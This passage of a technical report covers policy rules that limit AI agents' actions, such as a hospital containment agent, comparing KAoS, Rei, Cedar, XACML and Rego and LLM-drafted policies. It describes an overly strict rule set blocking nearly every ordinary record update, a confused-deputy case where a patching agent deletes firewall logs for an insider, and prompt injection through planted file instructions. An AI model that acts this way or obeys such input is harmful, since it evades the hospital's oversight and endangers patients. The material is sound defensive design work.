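- The shared environment is obligated to obtain approval before an outside agent moves in.

The domain's default determines which of these rules an administrator has to write. In a default-deny domain, the administrator must permit outsiders to use the environment but doesn't need to prohibit them from stopping it. In a default-allow domain, the administrator needs only the prohibition. If the centres copied rules unchanged from one domain to the other, they could end up with an environment that no outsider can use or that anyone can shut down.

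### Six rules for the hospital agent

The hospital chooses default deny and writes these rules:

| Kind | Actor | Constraint | Action | Attributes and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The containment agent | is authorised | to disconnect | an office computer, if the agent has disconnected fewer than ten in the past hour |
| Permission with approval | The containment agent | is authorised | to disconnect | any hospital computer, if the duty analyst has approved this request |
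| Prohibition | Any agent | is not authorised | to delete | a log record |
| Obligation to notify | The containment agent | is obligated | to notify the duty analyst | within one minute after disconnecting a computer |
| Obligation to review | The containment agent | is obligated | to ask the duty analyst to reconnect a computer or extend its disconnection | after the computer has been offline for four hours |
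| Waiver | The containment agent | is not obligated | to notify the duty analyst | after disconnecting a computer reserved for an announced exercise |

The prohibition guards against later changes to the rules. No rule currently permits the agent to delete logs, so the request would already be refused by default. But a year from now, an administrator might let all agents manage files on the storage servers without remembering that the logs are kept there. The hospital would then have one rule that allows the deletion and one that forbids it, and its order of precedence would determine which one applies.

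Luna would handle approval with a "before" obligation. The hospital instead makes approval a condition of the permission, which has the same effect and also works in languages without obligations. Either way, the rule must specify whose approval counts, and the agent must not be able to supply that approval itself. In a similar example from Joshi and colleagues, an agent may export a regulated dataset only if it presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. A credential that merely describes its holder as a compliance officer is not enough. Their prototype only simulates the credential check, so an organisation adopting the design would still have to build it.

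The hospital's review rule requires a person to decide whether to reconnect the computer. If the agent reconnected it automatically after four hours, that would help an employee whose laptop the security team had forgotten, but it would also let an attacker regain access just by waiting. The timer should run outside the agent so that reminders still go out if the agent crashes.

The waiver drops notification only for machines reserved for an exercise. Waiving it for the whole afternoon of the exercise would have been simpler, but a real attack that afternoon would then go unreported. The waiver also keeps the review duty, so the analyst still learns of an exercise machine that someone forgets to reconnect.

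### What an ontology adds

The hospital might also forbid every agent to restart a clinical device. The rule need not list patient monitors, infusion pumps, ventilators and scanners, because each is declared to be a kind of clinical device, just as a mail server is a kind of server. When the hospital buys its first dialysis machine, someone declares that it is a clinical device too, and the rule applies to it at once.

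In Joshi and colleagues' example of AgenticRei, one rule forbids agents to read protected health information. The ontology declares a patient's treatment plan and a genetic test result to be kinds of protected health information. When the system loads, a reasoner (software that infers the consequences of such declarations) works out the full set of subclasses, so the rule covers a treatment plan without mentioning it.

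Joshi and colleagues contrast this with Cedar and with Rego, the rule language of Open Policy Agent. They write that an author using those languages must list each type of resource or keep a separate list up to date with the organisation's systems, and that a type missing from the list stays unprotected until somebody notices. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because Cedar's documentation shows that a rule can apply to everything in a named group. The hospital could therefore put the dialysis machine in a group called "clinical" without changing the rule. The main difference is that a reasoner can infer membership from a chain of definitions, while in Cedar the application has to supply the membership as data. In both cases somebody has to enter the new machine, or a prohibition won't cover it.

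The wording of a rule determines how the agent treats an unclassified machine. The hospital's permission covers office computers, so the agent cannot use it to disconnect a device that nobody has classified. If the team had written "any computer that is not a clinical device", the system might let the agent disconnect that same device. Permissions are therefore safer when they list what is included rather than what is excluded. Neither wording helps when someone has put a machine in the wrong class. An infusion pump's controller may run on an ordinary desktop computer, and an inventory tool that classifies machines by operating system could easily record it as office equipment. The agent could then disconnect it without asking.

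### Action, object and requester

One scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners shows what can happen when a rule leaves too much out. An organisation uses an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch to every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group, because its permissions do not depend on who is asking.

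The organisation had in effect written a rule that the update agent may write files. Deleting a log counts as writing to the file system, so the rule allowed it. A better rule has at least three more specific parts:

- The action should be installing a patch, which excludes deleting files as a task in its own right.
- The object should be a patch that the vendor has signed and the organisation has approved, on a computer that the organisation manages. Without this part, the insider could supply a "patch" that contained a script for deleting the logs.
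- The requester should be a member of the privileged IT group. Without this part, anyone in the organisation could order an approved patch, and a patch that restarts every machine at noon can do considerable damage.

Under default deny, a rule with all three parts would have blocked both the patch and the log deletion that the insider requested. If an IT administrator had made the same request, the rule would have allowed only the patch.

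The agencies call the underlying pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to do what they could not do directly. The requester's identity must come from the system that logged the user in, because a deceived agent may pass on a false one. Even a verified identity offers little protection against prompt injection. If a legitimate administrator asks an agent to read a file that contains planted instructions, the administrator is still the requester on record, and only the limits on action and object can stop the agent from carrying out those instructions.

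### Duties in four policy languages

The hospital's permissions and its prohibition would be easy to write in any of the common policy languages, but its duties are harder. The need to express duties is a large part of why Joshi and colleagues revived Rei. They argue that XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permissions and prohibitions.

In Rei, a policy author can attach an obligation to a permission. One example policy lets an agent install software on a managed computer and obliges it to notify the chief information security officer. When the system permits the installation, it registers the obligation, sets a deadline and sends the agent the text of the duty along with the result. If the deadline passes without the notification, the system alerts someone. Rei can also waive a duty through a dispensation. In a banking example, a payments agent that makes a large payment must file a report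 with the US financial intelligence unit, but a dispensation lifts this duty when the other party belongs to a legally exempt class.

XACML has obligations too. *Obligations and advice*, documentation from the authorisation software vendor Axiomatics, gives an example in which permitting access to a medical record creates duties to log the access and tell the patient. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge XACML's obligations but regard them as notes to the enforcement point, because XACML does not track a duty from creation to fulfilment.

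Cedar's documentation supports a narrow version of their claim. A Cedar rule has one of two effects, permit or forbid, and neither is a duty. But an author can attach annotations to a rule. These are labels that Cedar ignores when it decides and that other software can read. The hospital's permission for office computers could look like this:

```
@after_permit("notify duty analyst within one minute")
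permit (
  principal == Agent::"containment",
  action == Action::"disconnect",
  resource in DeviceGroup::"office"
)
when { context.disconnections_past_hour < 10 };
```

Cedar returns its decision with the identifiers of the rules that determined it, so the enforcement point can look up the rule, read the annotation and send the notification. Rego is more direct because a rule can return any structured data. One answer could contain both "allow" and a list of duties with their deadlines.

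These languages can therefore express obligations, in that they can return a duty as data. They do not track whether anyone has carried it out, so the hospital would have to write or buy software that does. AgenticRei also leaves tracking to a separate component, its obligation manager. In the banking example, even the 15-day deadline for the report is in a comment, which the reasoner does not interpret. A component like the obligation manager could in principle take its duties from Cedar or Rego.

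Rei's advantage is that duties and waivers are part of the language, so an administrator can change one without touching the others. To express its waiver in Cedar, the hospital would have to split the permission into two rules, one for exercise machines and one for the rest, and put the annotation only on the second. That is manageable for one waiver, but with five duties that each have their own exceptions, the policy author might need up to 32 versions of the permission. Otherwise, the exceptions would have to move into the enforcement software, where they would be harder to find and review.

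| What the author needs | Rei in AgenticRei | XACML | Rego | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit and prohibit actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attach a duty to a permitted action | An obligation | An obligation addressed to the enforcement point | Data returned with the decision | An annotation that other software reads |
| Waive the duty | A dispensation | A condition the author adds | A condition the author adds | Separate rules with and without the annotation |
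| Cover new types of object | Subclasses inferred from an ontology | Attributes the application supplies | Data the application supplies | Groups the application supplies |
| Track whether the duty was met | A separate component | Other software | Other software | Other software |

The limit of ten disconnections an hour raises a similar problem. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) points out that Cedar is stateless by design, so it evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. The enforcement point therefore has to supply the count for the hospital's rule. If that software counts attempted disconnections instead of successful ones, or restarts from zero after a crash, the limit will be applied incorrectly even though the rule's text is correct.

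### Choosing from menus

Few security analysts would want to write Rei's ontology statements by hand, and Joshi and colleagues concede that writing such policies currently takes expertise in both governance and logic. KAoS addressed this with a graphical editor. An administrator starts with a generic sentence and clicks on any part to choose something more specific from a menu. To write the hospital's prohibition, they would set the actor to "any agent", the constraint to "is not authorised", the action to "delete" and the object to "log record". The editor takes its menus from the ontology and produces the formal version automatically.

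Menus prevent administrators from misspelling a class or referring to an action that does not exist. Administrators can still choose "computer" when they mean "office computer", and the mistaken rule will look as tidy as the correct one. The menus also contain only the terms in the ontology. If it has no term for a computer reserved for an exercise, the administrator cannot write the hospital's waiver until someone adds one.

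### Drafting rules with a language model

An organisation with hundreds of written requirements may find writing rules slow even with menus, and several research groups have used language models to draft them. The models are much better at writing valid rules than correct ones. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave two leading models 375 written requirements to turn into Cedar. GPT-6 Astra produced valid Cedar for 98% of the requirements and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, but only 34% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 31% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check on what they allowed and refused.

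In one of their examples, a company lets its finance managers pay approved invoices during business hours. A request from the corporate network removes the need for approval but not the limit on hours. An easy mistake is to write this exception as a separate rule, which lifts both restrictions and so permits payments from the corporate network at any hour. The hospital's permission with approval has the same form. It lifts the hourly limit, as the team intended. But if the team later adds to the first permission that no computer in the emergency department may go offline during a major incident, an approved request will bypass that restriction too.

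Zhou and colleagues also trained a small open model on several thousand verified examples. It got 47% of the policies right, well ahead of both larger models. Some of the failures may come from errors in the checks, which another system, AutoCedar, built from the written requirements. When its developers tested AutoCedar separately, it misread about one requirement in ten.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes that system. A reviewer approves the meaning of the requirements before a model writes any policy. The model first proposes a vocabulary and then a short formal condition for each sentence of the requirements, and the reviewer accepts or rejects these one at a time. The software uses the approved pieces to calculate what the policy must allow (the floor) and the most it may allow (the ceiling). For the hospital, the floor would include disconnecting a billing laptop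 when the agent has disconnected only three computers that hour, and the ceiling would exclude disconnecting a patient monitor without approval. The model then drafts a policy, and a verifier checks it against the floor and the ceiling for all possible requests. If the draft fails, the verifier usually returns a request that the draft handles wrongly, and the model is told whether to tighten or loosen the policy.

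Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements, each with a correct policy for comparison. When a model wrote the policy directly, it matched the correct one in 132 cases, or 66%. With AutoCedar, the same model matched it in 178, or 89%. Three runs did not finish. In the other 19 cases, the policy passed every check, but the approved target was wrong. Seventeen of those targets required the policy to allow something that should have been refused.

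So a model with a verifier is good at meeting a stated target, but stating the target is difficult. AutoCedar succeeded on all 221 tasks in a separate benchmark that supplied the target. Ambiguity and vocabulary remain problems, as they are in rules that people write. In a music-sharing example, "the producer may also download any track" could give producers a right of their own, or it could limit downloads to band members who are also producers. The vocabulary can also be too coarse. If the system records only that someone is a "band member", a member of any band can download the album, and no later check will detect the error because the vocabulary cannot distinguish one band from another.

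Coarse vocabulary caused many more wrong decisions when a model worked without AutoCedar. On requests based on the requirements of iTrust, a medical-records system, the direct method correctly decided only 51 of the 189 requests that its vocabulary could express, while AutoCedar correctly decided 179 of 181. Vatsa and colleagues attribute the direct method's errors to generic resource types and broad actions, the same fault as in the patching agent's write access.

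Much depends on the reviewer, who may be a person or another language model. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. The studies of approval fatigue give some reason for caution, though a reviewer of rules has more time than an analyst during an attack and can consult whoever wrote the requirement. AutoCedar also links each condition to the sentence it came from, so when a requirement turns out to be wrong, the reviewer has to recheck only the parts that depend on it.

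Formal proof can create too much confidence in a policy. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a policy as a Python function, along with conditions that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then runs tests, and a verifier tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. But both the function and the conditions come from a model's interpretation of the same request. If the model wrongly takes "clinical device" to mean only devices attached to a patient, the function and the conditions may share the mistake, and the proof will still succeed.

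VeriGuard also uses a language model while the agent is running. In the experiments by Miculicich and colleagues, the model extracts the function's arguments, such as whether a machine is clinical, from the agent's data. A function that correctly blocks the disconnection of clinical machines will still let the agent disconnect a ventilator if the model labels it an office computer. The hospital could avoid this by taking the classification from its inventory.

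In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's drafts vary by asking it to write policies for the same function several times, at the setting that makes its output least random. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the drafts averaged 0.91 for structure but only 0.60 for meaning. Two administrators who gave the same model the same task could end up with policies that look alike but permit different things.

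In CSAgent, a system built by Gong and colleagues, developers generate the policies once, before release, so that everyone uses the same version and can correct it. Each policy is indexed by function and by the user's likely purpose. For example, an agent clearing out temporary files may delete only old files in temporary folders, while an agent asked to remove a particular file may delete only that file. In tests on three benchmarks, CSAgent blocked over 99% of attacks but reduced the agents' usefulness by 9%. Gong and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the policies are correct or complete, so they collect reports of wrong decisions to help developers refine the policies. CSAgent also relies on a language model at runtime to work out the user's purpose.

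A draft can also be too strict. Mondl and colleagues converted an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, using one model to write the rules and others to criticise them. Earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of the 88. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary, harmless tasks. In one set of recordings, the new rules blocked 79 of the 84 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and in another they blocked all 89.

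Mondl and colleagues present these figures as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. They may be right, since two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before each change, and the recorded agents may not have done so. But Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under the rules, and a hospital could hardly use an agent that was stopped nearly every time it tried to update a record. They warn that developers respond to overly strict policies by switching the protection off.

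Other methods do without formal rules. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Kholkar and Ahuja use a model to extract structured policies from an organisation's design documents, with links back to the source text. The system then turns these policies into prompts for language models that judge the agent's behaviour at runtime. Joshi and colleagues welcome the extraction but object that using language models as judges brings back the unpredictability an external check was meant to remove. They suggest feeding the extracted policies into a deterministic engine instead.

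The hospital hardly needs a model to draft six rules. An administrator can write them in an afternoon and spend the time saved on the inventory. A drafting model becomes attractive when there are hundreds of requirements, but that is also when people are least able to check the draft by reading it. Before approving a draft, the team can test it on requests whose correct outcomes they already know, such as those involving an eleventh laptop, an unclassified pump, or an approved disconnection during a major incident.

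## Resolving conflicts between rules

Two sensible rules can require and prohibit the same action. For example, after ransomware strikes a neighbouring hospital, a hospital's security team obliges its containment agent to disconnect any infected computer. The team adds a matching permission so that default deny does not block the duty. The medical director then prohibits the agent from disconnecting clinical machines, to protect patients. If the agent finds malware on a patient monitor, it cannot comply with both the obligation and the prohibition.

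### What counts as a conflict

Two rules conflict when they impose opposed constraints on at least one possible action. KAoS has three opposed pairs: permission and prohibition, obligation and waiver, and obligation and prohibition. A permission and a waiver do not conflict, because an agent may be free to do something it has no duty to do.

An action can fall under both rules only if the rules overlap in actor, action and context. If one rule covers actors A₁, actions X₁ and contexts C₁, and the other covers A₂, X₂ and C₂, then A₁ ∩ A₂, X₁ ∩ X₂ and C₁ ∩ C₂ must all be non-empty. The hospital's rules cover the same agent and action, and their contexts overlap when a clinical machine is infected.

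Neither rule mentions the other's class of machine, so an administrator could easily miss the conflict. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) gives a similar example, in which one rule lets an actor communicate with everyone in a group and a later rule forbids it to communicate with one member. KAoS can detect the conflict because its ontology records who belongs to the group.

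### Checking twice in KAoS

Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management* that KAoS first looks for conflicts when an administrator writes or changes a rule. If the new rule conflicts with an existing rule of equal rank, KAoS rejects it and recommends repairs. If one of the two ranks higher, KAoS accepts both.

When rules conflict, the administrator can remove one of them, change its priority or harmonise it, which means narrowing it until it no longer overlaps. In 2004 Jung and colleagues were also developing a way to split a rule so that an administrator could give the overlapping part its own priority.

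Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, set out how harmonisation works. The software subtracts the higher-ranked rule from the lower-ranked one. Suppose the lower-ranked rule covers actors A, actions X and targets T, and the higher-ranked rule covers A′, X′ and T′. Up to three smaller rules remain, where \ means "except":

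- (A \ A′) × X × T
- (A ∩ A′) × (X \ X′) × T
- (A ∩ A′) × (X ∩ X′) × (T \ T′)

The hospital's two rules have the same actor and action and differ only in which computers they cover. If the prohibition ranks higher, the obligation applies only to infected computers that are not clinical. If the obligation ranks higher, the prohibition applies only to clinical computers that are not infected, so the infected monitor goes offline.

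KAoS uses the ranking again when an agent requests an action. It collects the permissions and prohibitions that apply, groups them by rank and follows the highest-ranked group. Any one rule in that group is enough to decide the request, because the earlier check prevents conflicts between rules of equal rank. If no rule applies, KAoS uses the domain's default. Uszok and colleagues report that this takes a few milliseconds because the slower reasoning is already done.

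### Ranking by number or by reason

KAoS originally ranked rules by number. This is fast, because the software only has to compare a new rule with rules that have the same number. But Uszok and colleagues found that people may struggle to choose meaningful numbers and to keep track of how they relate.

Numeric priorities also make it easy to override a rule by accident. Suppose the hospital's ban on deleting logs has priority 50, and KAoS rejects an administrator's new file-cleanup rule because it conflicts with the ban. If the administrator saves the new rule at priority 51 instead, KAoS accepts it, and the ban no longer protects any log that the cleanup rule covers.

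By 2008 the KAoS developers were adding logical precedence, which ranks rules by a stated reason. The reasons they list would treat the infected monitor differently:

| Basis for ranking | Example | Result for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Author or role | A domain administrator's rules outrank a user's | The prohibition wins if the medical director outranks the head of security |
| Recency | Newer rules outrank older ones | The prohibition wins, but only because the medical director wrote last |
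| Specificity | A rule on one directory outranks a rule on the whole volume | No answer, because neither "infected" nor "clinical" includes the other |
| Type of rule | Prohibitions outrank permissions | The prohibition defeats the matching permission |
| Named level | High outranks medium | Whichever rule the hospital has put at the higher level |

*Priorities are available and useful* adds the reliability of a rule's source as a basis, and puts catch-all rules last.

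These reasons for preferring one rule over another can conflict, so an organisation that uses several must also rank them. How broadly a rule applies can count for or against it. In Uszok and colleagues' examples, rules for a large domain outrank rules for its subdomains, while rules for one model of robot outrank rules for robots in general. Letting the newest rule win is a poor way to resolve conflicts between security rules, because anyone who can add a rule can then override any earlier one.

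### The infected monitor under each scheme

Other policy systems settle conflicts differently. This table shows what happens when the agent asks to disconnect the monitor:

| Scheme | What settles the conflict | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| KAoS, equal ranks | KAoS rejects the later rule, so the conflict never reaches the agent | Depends on the repair |
| KAoS, different ranks | The higher-ranked rule | Stays online if the prohibition ranks higher |
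| Cedar | A prohibition always wins | Stays online |
| XACML, deny-overrides | A single refusal wins | Stays online |
| XACML, permit-overrides | A single permission wins | Goes offline |
| XACML, first-applicable | The first applicable rule in the list | Depends on the order of the list |
| Rego | The logic the author has written | Depends on that logic |
| AgenticRei | A named priority between the two rules | Stays online if the priority favours the prohibition |

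Cedar's documentation defends the fixed order on the grounds that people can understand a prohibition without reading any of the permissions. No permission added later can weaken the prohibition. Joshi and colleagues see the fixed order as a limitation, because a policy author cannot give a particular permission precedence over a particular prohibition.

In AgenticRei, a policy author can give one rule priority over another. Joshi and colleagues make each priority a named object in the policy, which a higher authority can govern and an auditor can inspect. The drawback is that anyone reading a prohibition, such as one issued by a medical director, must also search for priorities that override it.

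In XACML, the policy's author chooses how to resolve conflicts by selecting a combining algorithm. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) is a draft that generalises XACML beyond its original XML format. It keeps the three algorithms in the table and lets users define others. XACML 3.0 also had an algorithm called only-one-applicable, which returned an error when more than one policy applied. OASIS dropped it from the 2024 draft of XACML 4.0.

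Rego gives no special meaning to the words "allow" and "deny". The hospital's author might write one rule that allows infected computers to be disconnected and another that denies disconnecting clinical machines. If the enforcement point reads only the "allow" result, the infected monitor goes offline. The author has to combine the two results, for example by allowing an action only when no denial applies. If two definitions of a single-valued rule give different answers, Open Policy Agent reports an error. Joshi and colleagues say that it settles conflicts by the order in which it loads policy bundles, but that does not describe conflicts within a set of Rego rules.

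None of these results fully handles the duty to disconnect. Cedar cannot express duties, so it refuses the request without recording that the agent was supposed to make it. In XACML, if the decision to confirm an infection carries an obligation to disconnect the machine, the enforcement point might disconnect it without checking the prohibition. The enforcement point should submit the disconnection as a separate request.

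### Which outcome fails safely

The hospital should give the prohibition priority. If an analyst can answer within ten minutes, a mistaken refusal delays the disconnection by at most ten minutes, while a mistaken disconnection could cause staff to miss an alarm. But refusal alone leaves malware on the monitor with nobody informed, so the hospital needs to replace the overridden duty with a new one. When the system refuses to disconnect an infected clinical machine, the agent must notify the duty analyst at once. If the analyst does not answer, the system should call someone else.

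The medical director's prohibition also goes too far, because under Cedar it would block disconnections that the duty analyst has approved. The hospital can add an "unless" clause that lifts the prohibition after approval. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, documentation for a service that checks agents' tool calls, notes that such a clause does not itself grant permission. The hospital already has a rule that permits approved disconnections, so it only needs to add the clause.

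That clause could cause a more dangerous fault when a request lacks the field that records approval. Cedar cannot evaluate the clause, so it skips the whole prohibition, and the permission for infected computers lets the agent disconnect the monitor. Cedar's designers chose to skip rules that produce errors because otherwise one error in a new rule could make an application refuse every request. Cedar does report the error, so the hospital's enforcement point can refuse any disconnection request that produces one. The rule's author should also write the clause so that it treats a missing field as no approval.

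OASIS's XACML 3.0 standard is more cautious here. Under its older version of deny-overrides, an error in a prohibition produces an error result even if another rule permits the action. When the algorithm combines whole policies instead of individual rules, an error produces a refusal.

### Exceptions in an emergency

The simplest kind of exception is a rule that depends on the alert level. KAoS can restrict a rule to certain situations, so during a red alert the hospital could let its agent disconnect a hundred office computers an hour instead of ten. Staff can discuss and test such a rule in advance.

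If the alert level rises automatically with the number of alerts, an attacker could then send a burst of fake alerts to raise it to red and use the agent to take a hundred computers offline every hour. The head of security operations should therefore set the level, and it should drop back after a few hours unless someone renews it. Rules that depend on past events have a similar weakness. Uszok and colleagues describe a rule that refuses access to anyone with two or more failed logons in the past five days. An attacker who knows the duty analyst's username could lock the analyst out with two failed logons.

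An unforeseen emergency may require an override. In AgenticRei's data-export example, a named priority puts the permission for agents with a compliance credential above the general ban. However, the rule checks only who issued the credential, so one that the compliance authority issued for a single regulated dataset would also unlock the others.

The hospital's override should be narrower. The on-call medical lead could issue a credential that lets the agent disconnect one named monitor, once, within the next 30 minutes. Neither the agent nor the person requesting the override should be able to issue it. An attacker who conspicuously infects one monitor to obtain an override could not use that credential to disconnect the ward's other monitors. An attacker could still steal the medical lead's login or mislead the lead about the patient's condition, so the lead should confirm the situation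 with the ward.

The end of an exception also needs planning. When the credential expires, the system blocks further disconnections but does not reconnect the monitor. The hospital's existing rule requires a review after four hours, which is much too long a wait for a clinical machine.

In Cedar, a prohibition can be overridden only if its author has provided for this in the rule. A product built on Cedar may work differently. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service with a configurable priority, under which a prohibition does not necessarily take precedence. An administrator who moves rules between Cedar-based products needs to check how each product resolves conflicts.

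KAoS has a component, Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy), that can itself evaluate whether to make an exception by comparing the expected value of changing an agent's permissions and duties with that of leaving them alone. While developing the method, Jung and colleagues listed four ways to expand what an agent can achieve: removing an obstacle in its environment, adding permissions, bringing in help or reducing its other duties. For the infected monitor, staff might remove the obstacle by moving the patient to a spare monitor, so that no one would need to lift the prohibition while a patient depends on the machine.

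Such a component might use the hospital's original threshold of about 91% for disconnecting a clinical machine without asking. It would keep the prohibition in place if the chance that the infection is real were 85%, and lift it if the chance were 95%.

An attacker who can plant enough evidence to raise the estimate from 85% to 95% could therefore get the monitor disconnected. The attacker could also do this by preventing the analyst from answering, which raises the expected harm from waiting. The calculation is useful as advice to the medical lead, but the hospital should not let it change the rules for clinical machines on its own.

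### Rules from more than one organisation

Bradshaw and colleagues describe a conflict from a simulated military coalition. The coalition allowed any action that no rule prohibited. One member, the fictitious country of Arabello, prohibited agents at its headquarters from communicating with outsiders. Its administrators later wanted an intelligence agent to send the coalition reports on enemy submarines, so they added a higher-ranked permission. KAoS subtracted this from the prohibition, which left three narrower ones:

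- Arabello's other agents may not communicate with outsiders.
- The intelligence agent may not communicate with outsiders who do not belong to the coalition.
- The intelligence agent may not send the coalition messages that fail a filter on their content.

The ranking was possible because Arabello controlled both rules. If the hospital hires an outside security provider, the provider's priority 80 cannot be compared directly with the hospital's priority 60. The contract must specify whose rules prevail on which machines. One workable arrangement lets either organisation refuse an action. The provider then cannot force a disconnection on the ward, but the hospital can also block one that would protect the provider's other customers.

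Conflicts are harder to resolve when one authority lets another write some of its rules. Joshi and colleagues describe an open problem, which is how to let a subordinate authority extend its parent's rules without overriding them. They hope a solution would prevent what they call authority creep, in which people gradually relax the limits on an agent without anyone deciding to give it more power. For example, raising a payments agent's spending limit under such a solution would require the parent's approval.

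Cedar solves part of the problem by making prohibitions override permissions. If a hospital group prohibits unapproved clinical disconnections, a member hospital cannot override that with a permission. But suppose the group also obliges its hospitals to disconnect infected laboratory computers within an hour, and one hospital prohibits disconnecting any laboratory computer. That prohibition overrides the group's obligation, even though the hospital has only added a restriction.

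A subordinate can also change what a rule covers without editing the rule. If the member hospital reclassifies its patient monitors as office equipment, the group's prohibition no longer protects them. Any protocol for delegated rules would therefore have to control changes to the ontology and the inventory too.

### What analysis can prove in advance

Static analysis, which examines rules without running the agent, can prove for many rule languages that no request falls under two opposed rules, or find a request that does. In limited tests, Bradshaw and colleagues found that KAoS checked and harmonised rules in a fraction of a second, although loading a new rule into the reasoner took about ten times as long. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decision procedure follows default deny.

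KAoS's reasoner can flag possible conflicts that cannot occur. For example, one rule might let employees use their own department's printers while another forbids them to use other departments' printers. No print job falls under both rules, but the reasoner cannot compare an employee's department with a printer's, so a separate check has to rule the conflict out.

Checking rules in pairs can also miss a problem. Jung and colleagues describe one rule that stops actors in a domain from communicating with each other and another that stops them from communicating with anyone outside. The rules do not conflict, but together they prevent all communication. Joshi and colleagues' example policy for a payments agent has a similar problem. It permits payments that the treasury has approved but contains no permission for ordinary ones, so on its own, under default deny, it would block every payment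 without approval. A verifier could find either problem if someone used it to check whether any message or ordinary payment could get through.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei currently lacks static analysis. This is a serious gap because Rei relies on named priorities, and someone writing a policy may not notice that two rules conflict and need a priority set between them.

Analysis of the rules cannot establish that the hospital has ranked them wisely, that its inventory lists every monitor as clinical, or that people will be able to carry out their duties. Jung and colleagues note that an actor's earlier obligations or a shortage of resources can make a rule impossible to follow. If malware reaches 40 monitors at once and the only analyst needs three minutes to review each, the analyst will take two hours to reach the last decision, even though none of the rules conflict.

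## Checking each action outside the agent

Once the hospital has set its rules and their order of precedence, software has to apply them each time the agent acts. Comparing a request with six rules is easy, but it is harder to give the decision point accurate facts and to make sure the agent cannot bypass it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an alert reports that BILL-0417, a laptop in the billing office, is contacting a known malicious server. The agent searches the logs, and its language model produces a call to the disconnect function with the laptop's name and a short reason. The call alone doesn't disconnect the laptop, because the agent has no password for the network equipment.

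The enforcement point intercepts the call and collects the facts the rules use. It takes the agent's identity from the agent's certificate, the laptop's class from the hospital's inventory, and the number of recent disconnections from its own counter. It leaves out the agent's stated reason, because no rule uses it and an attacker may have influenced it. The decision point then receives the containment agent's request to disconnect an office computer, along with the facts that there were three disconnections in the past hour and that this one has no approval.

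The permission for office computers applies and no prohibition does, so the decision point returns a permit with a duty to notify the analyst within a minute. The enforcement point logs in to the network equipment with its own password, disconnects the laptop, raises the counter to four and starts the notification timer. The agent receives a result only after these steps.

If the agent had named a patient monitor, it would have received a refusal instead. Including a reason helps a language-model agent change its plan, for example by asking the analyst for approval. KAoS reports which policy blocked an action, but Uszok and colleagues note that some secure applications should not release this information. An attacker who controlled the agent could use detailed refusals to work out the rules. The hospital might therefore tell the agent only that disconnecting a clinical device needs approval.

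If the counter is at eight and the agent sends five requests at once, a badly written enforcement point could check each one against eight and permit them all, bringing the total to thirteen. The enforcement point should reserve a place under the limit before each disconnection and release the place if the disconnection fails.

### The KAoS Guard

In KAoS, a component called the Guard makes these decisions. Reasoning over an ontology takes too long to repeat for every action, so a directory service does the reasoning beforehand. It converts each policy into an entry in a structure like a hash table, which software can search quickly. Each entry lists the attributes of the controlled action and the acceptable values for each attribute.

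The conversion also replaces abstract terms with terms the application uses. In an example from Uszok and colleagues, a policy covers the publication of weather reports, but the application has only a general method for publishing. The converted policy applies to that method whenever the item is a weather report. A hospital rule on "taking a clinical device offline" would likewise become a rule on using the disconnect function for machines in the clinical class.

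An application can query the Guard to check whether an action is allowed and which duties come with it. It can also submit a partial description of an action and receive the permitted values for the rest. For example, a radio operator's software can request the maximum power and frequency range allowed in a given area. An agent that makes such queries before it plans will make fewer requests that the Guard refuses.

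A Guard can save its policies and later start from the saved copy without contacting the directory service, so it can govern a standalone sensor. The isolated military vehicles in Kott's design would need something similar. However, a disconnected Guard applies the rules from its last contact. If the hospital withdraws a permission at noon, a Guard that lost contact at eleven will keep granting it.

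In 2008 the KAoS developers had nearly finished a way for Guards to pass updates directly to one another on networks with unreliable links. This would shorten the delay but would not help a Guard that could not reach any others. An expiry time on the saved copy would limit the damage, because after that time the Guard could allow only the few actions the organisation had approved for an isolated agent.

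### AgenticRei's three steps

AgenticRei, the prototype for language-model agents, divides the check into steps that Joshi and colleagues call extract, evaluate and apply.

- **Extract:** software in the agent framework intercepts every outgoing tool call and every message to another agent. It reduces each one to a subject, an action and a resource, such as the containment agent, "disconnect" and BILL-0417. The framework has already confirmed that the call has the right form, so the extractor works with named fields instead of free text. It also discards any credential whose issuer the policy does not trust.
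- **Evaluate:** a policy engine looks up the request and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny", with any duties attached to a permission.
- **Apply:** the framework carries out the call or returns a notice of violation. If the permission carries a duty, the framework adds the text of the duty to the result.

The last step leaves the duty to the agent, which may fail to perform it. For a simple duty such as notifying the analyst, the hospital could have the enforcement point send the message itself.

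AgenticRei refuses an action after any internal failure, such as a timeout, a software error or a missing rule. This is sensible for a payments agent, which should not pay anyone while its rules are unavailable. With a containment agent, however, an attacker could stop the defence by overloading the decision point or cutting its connection.

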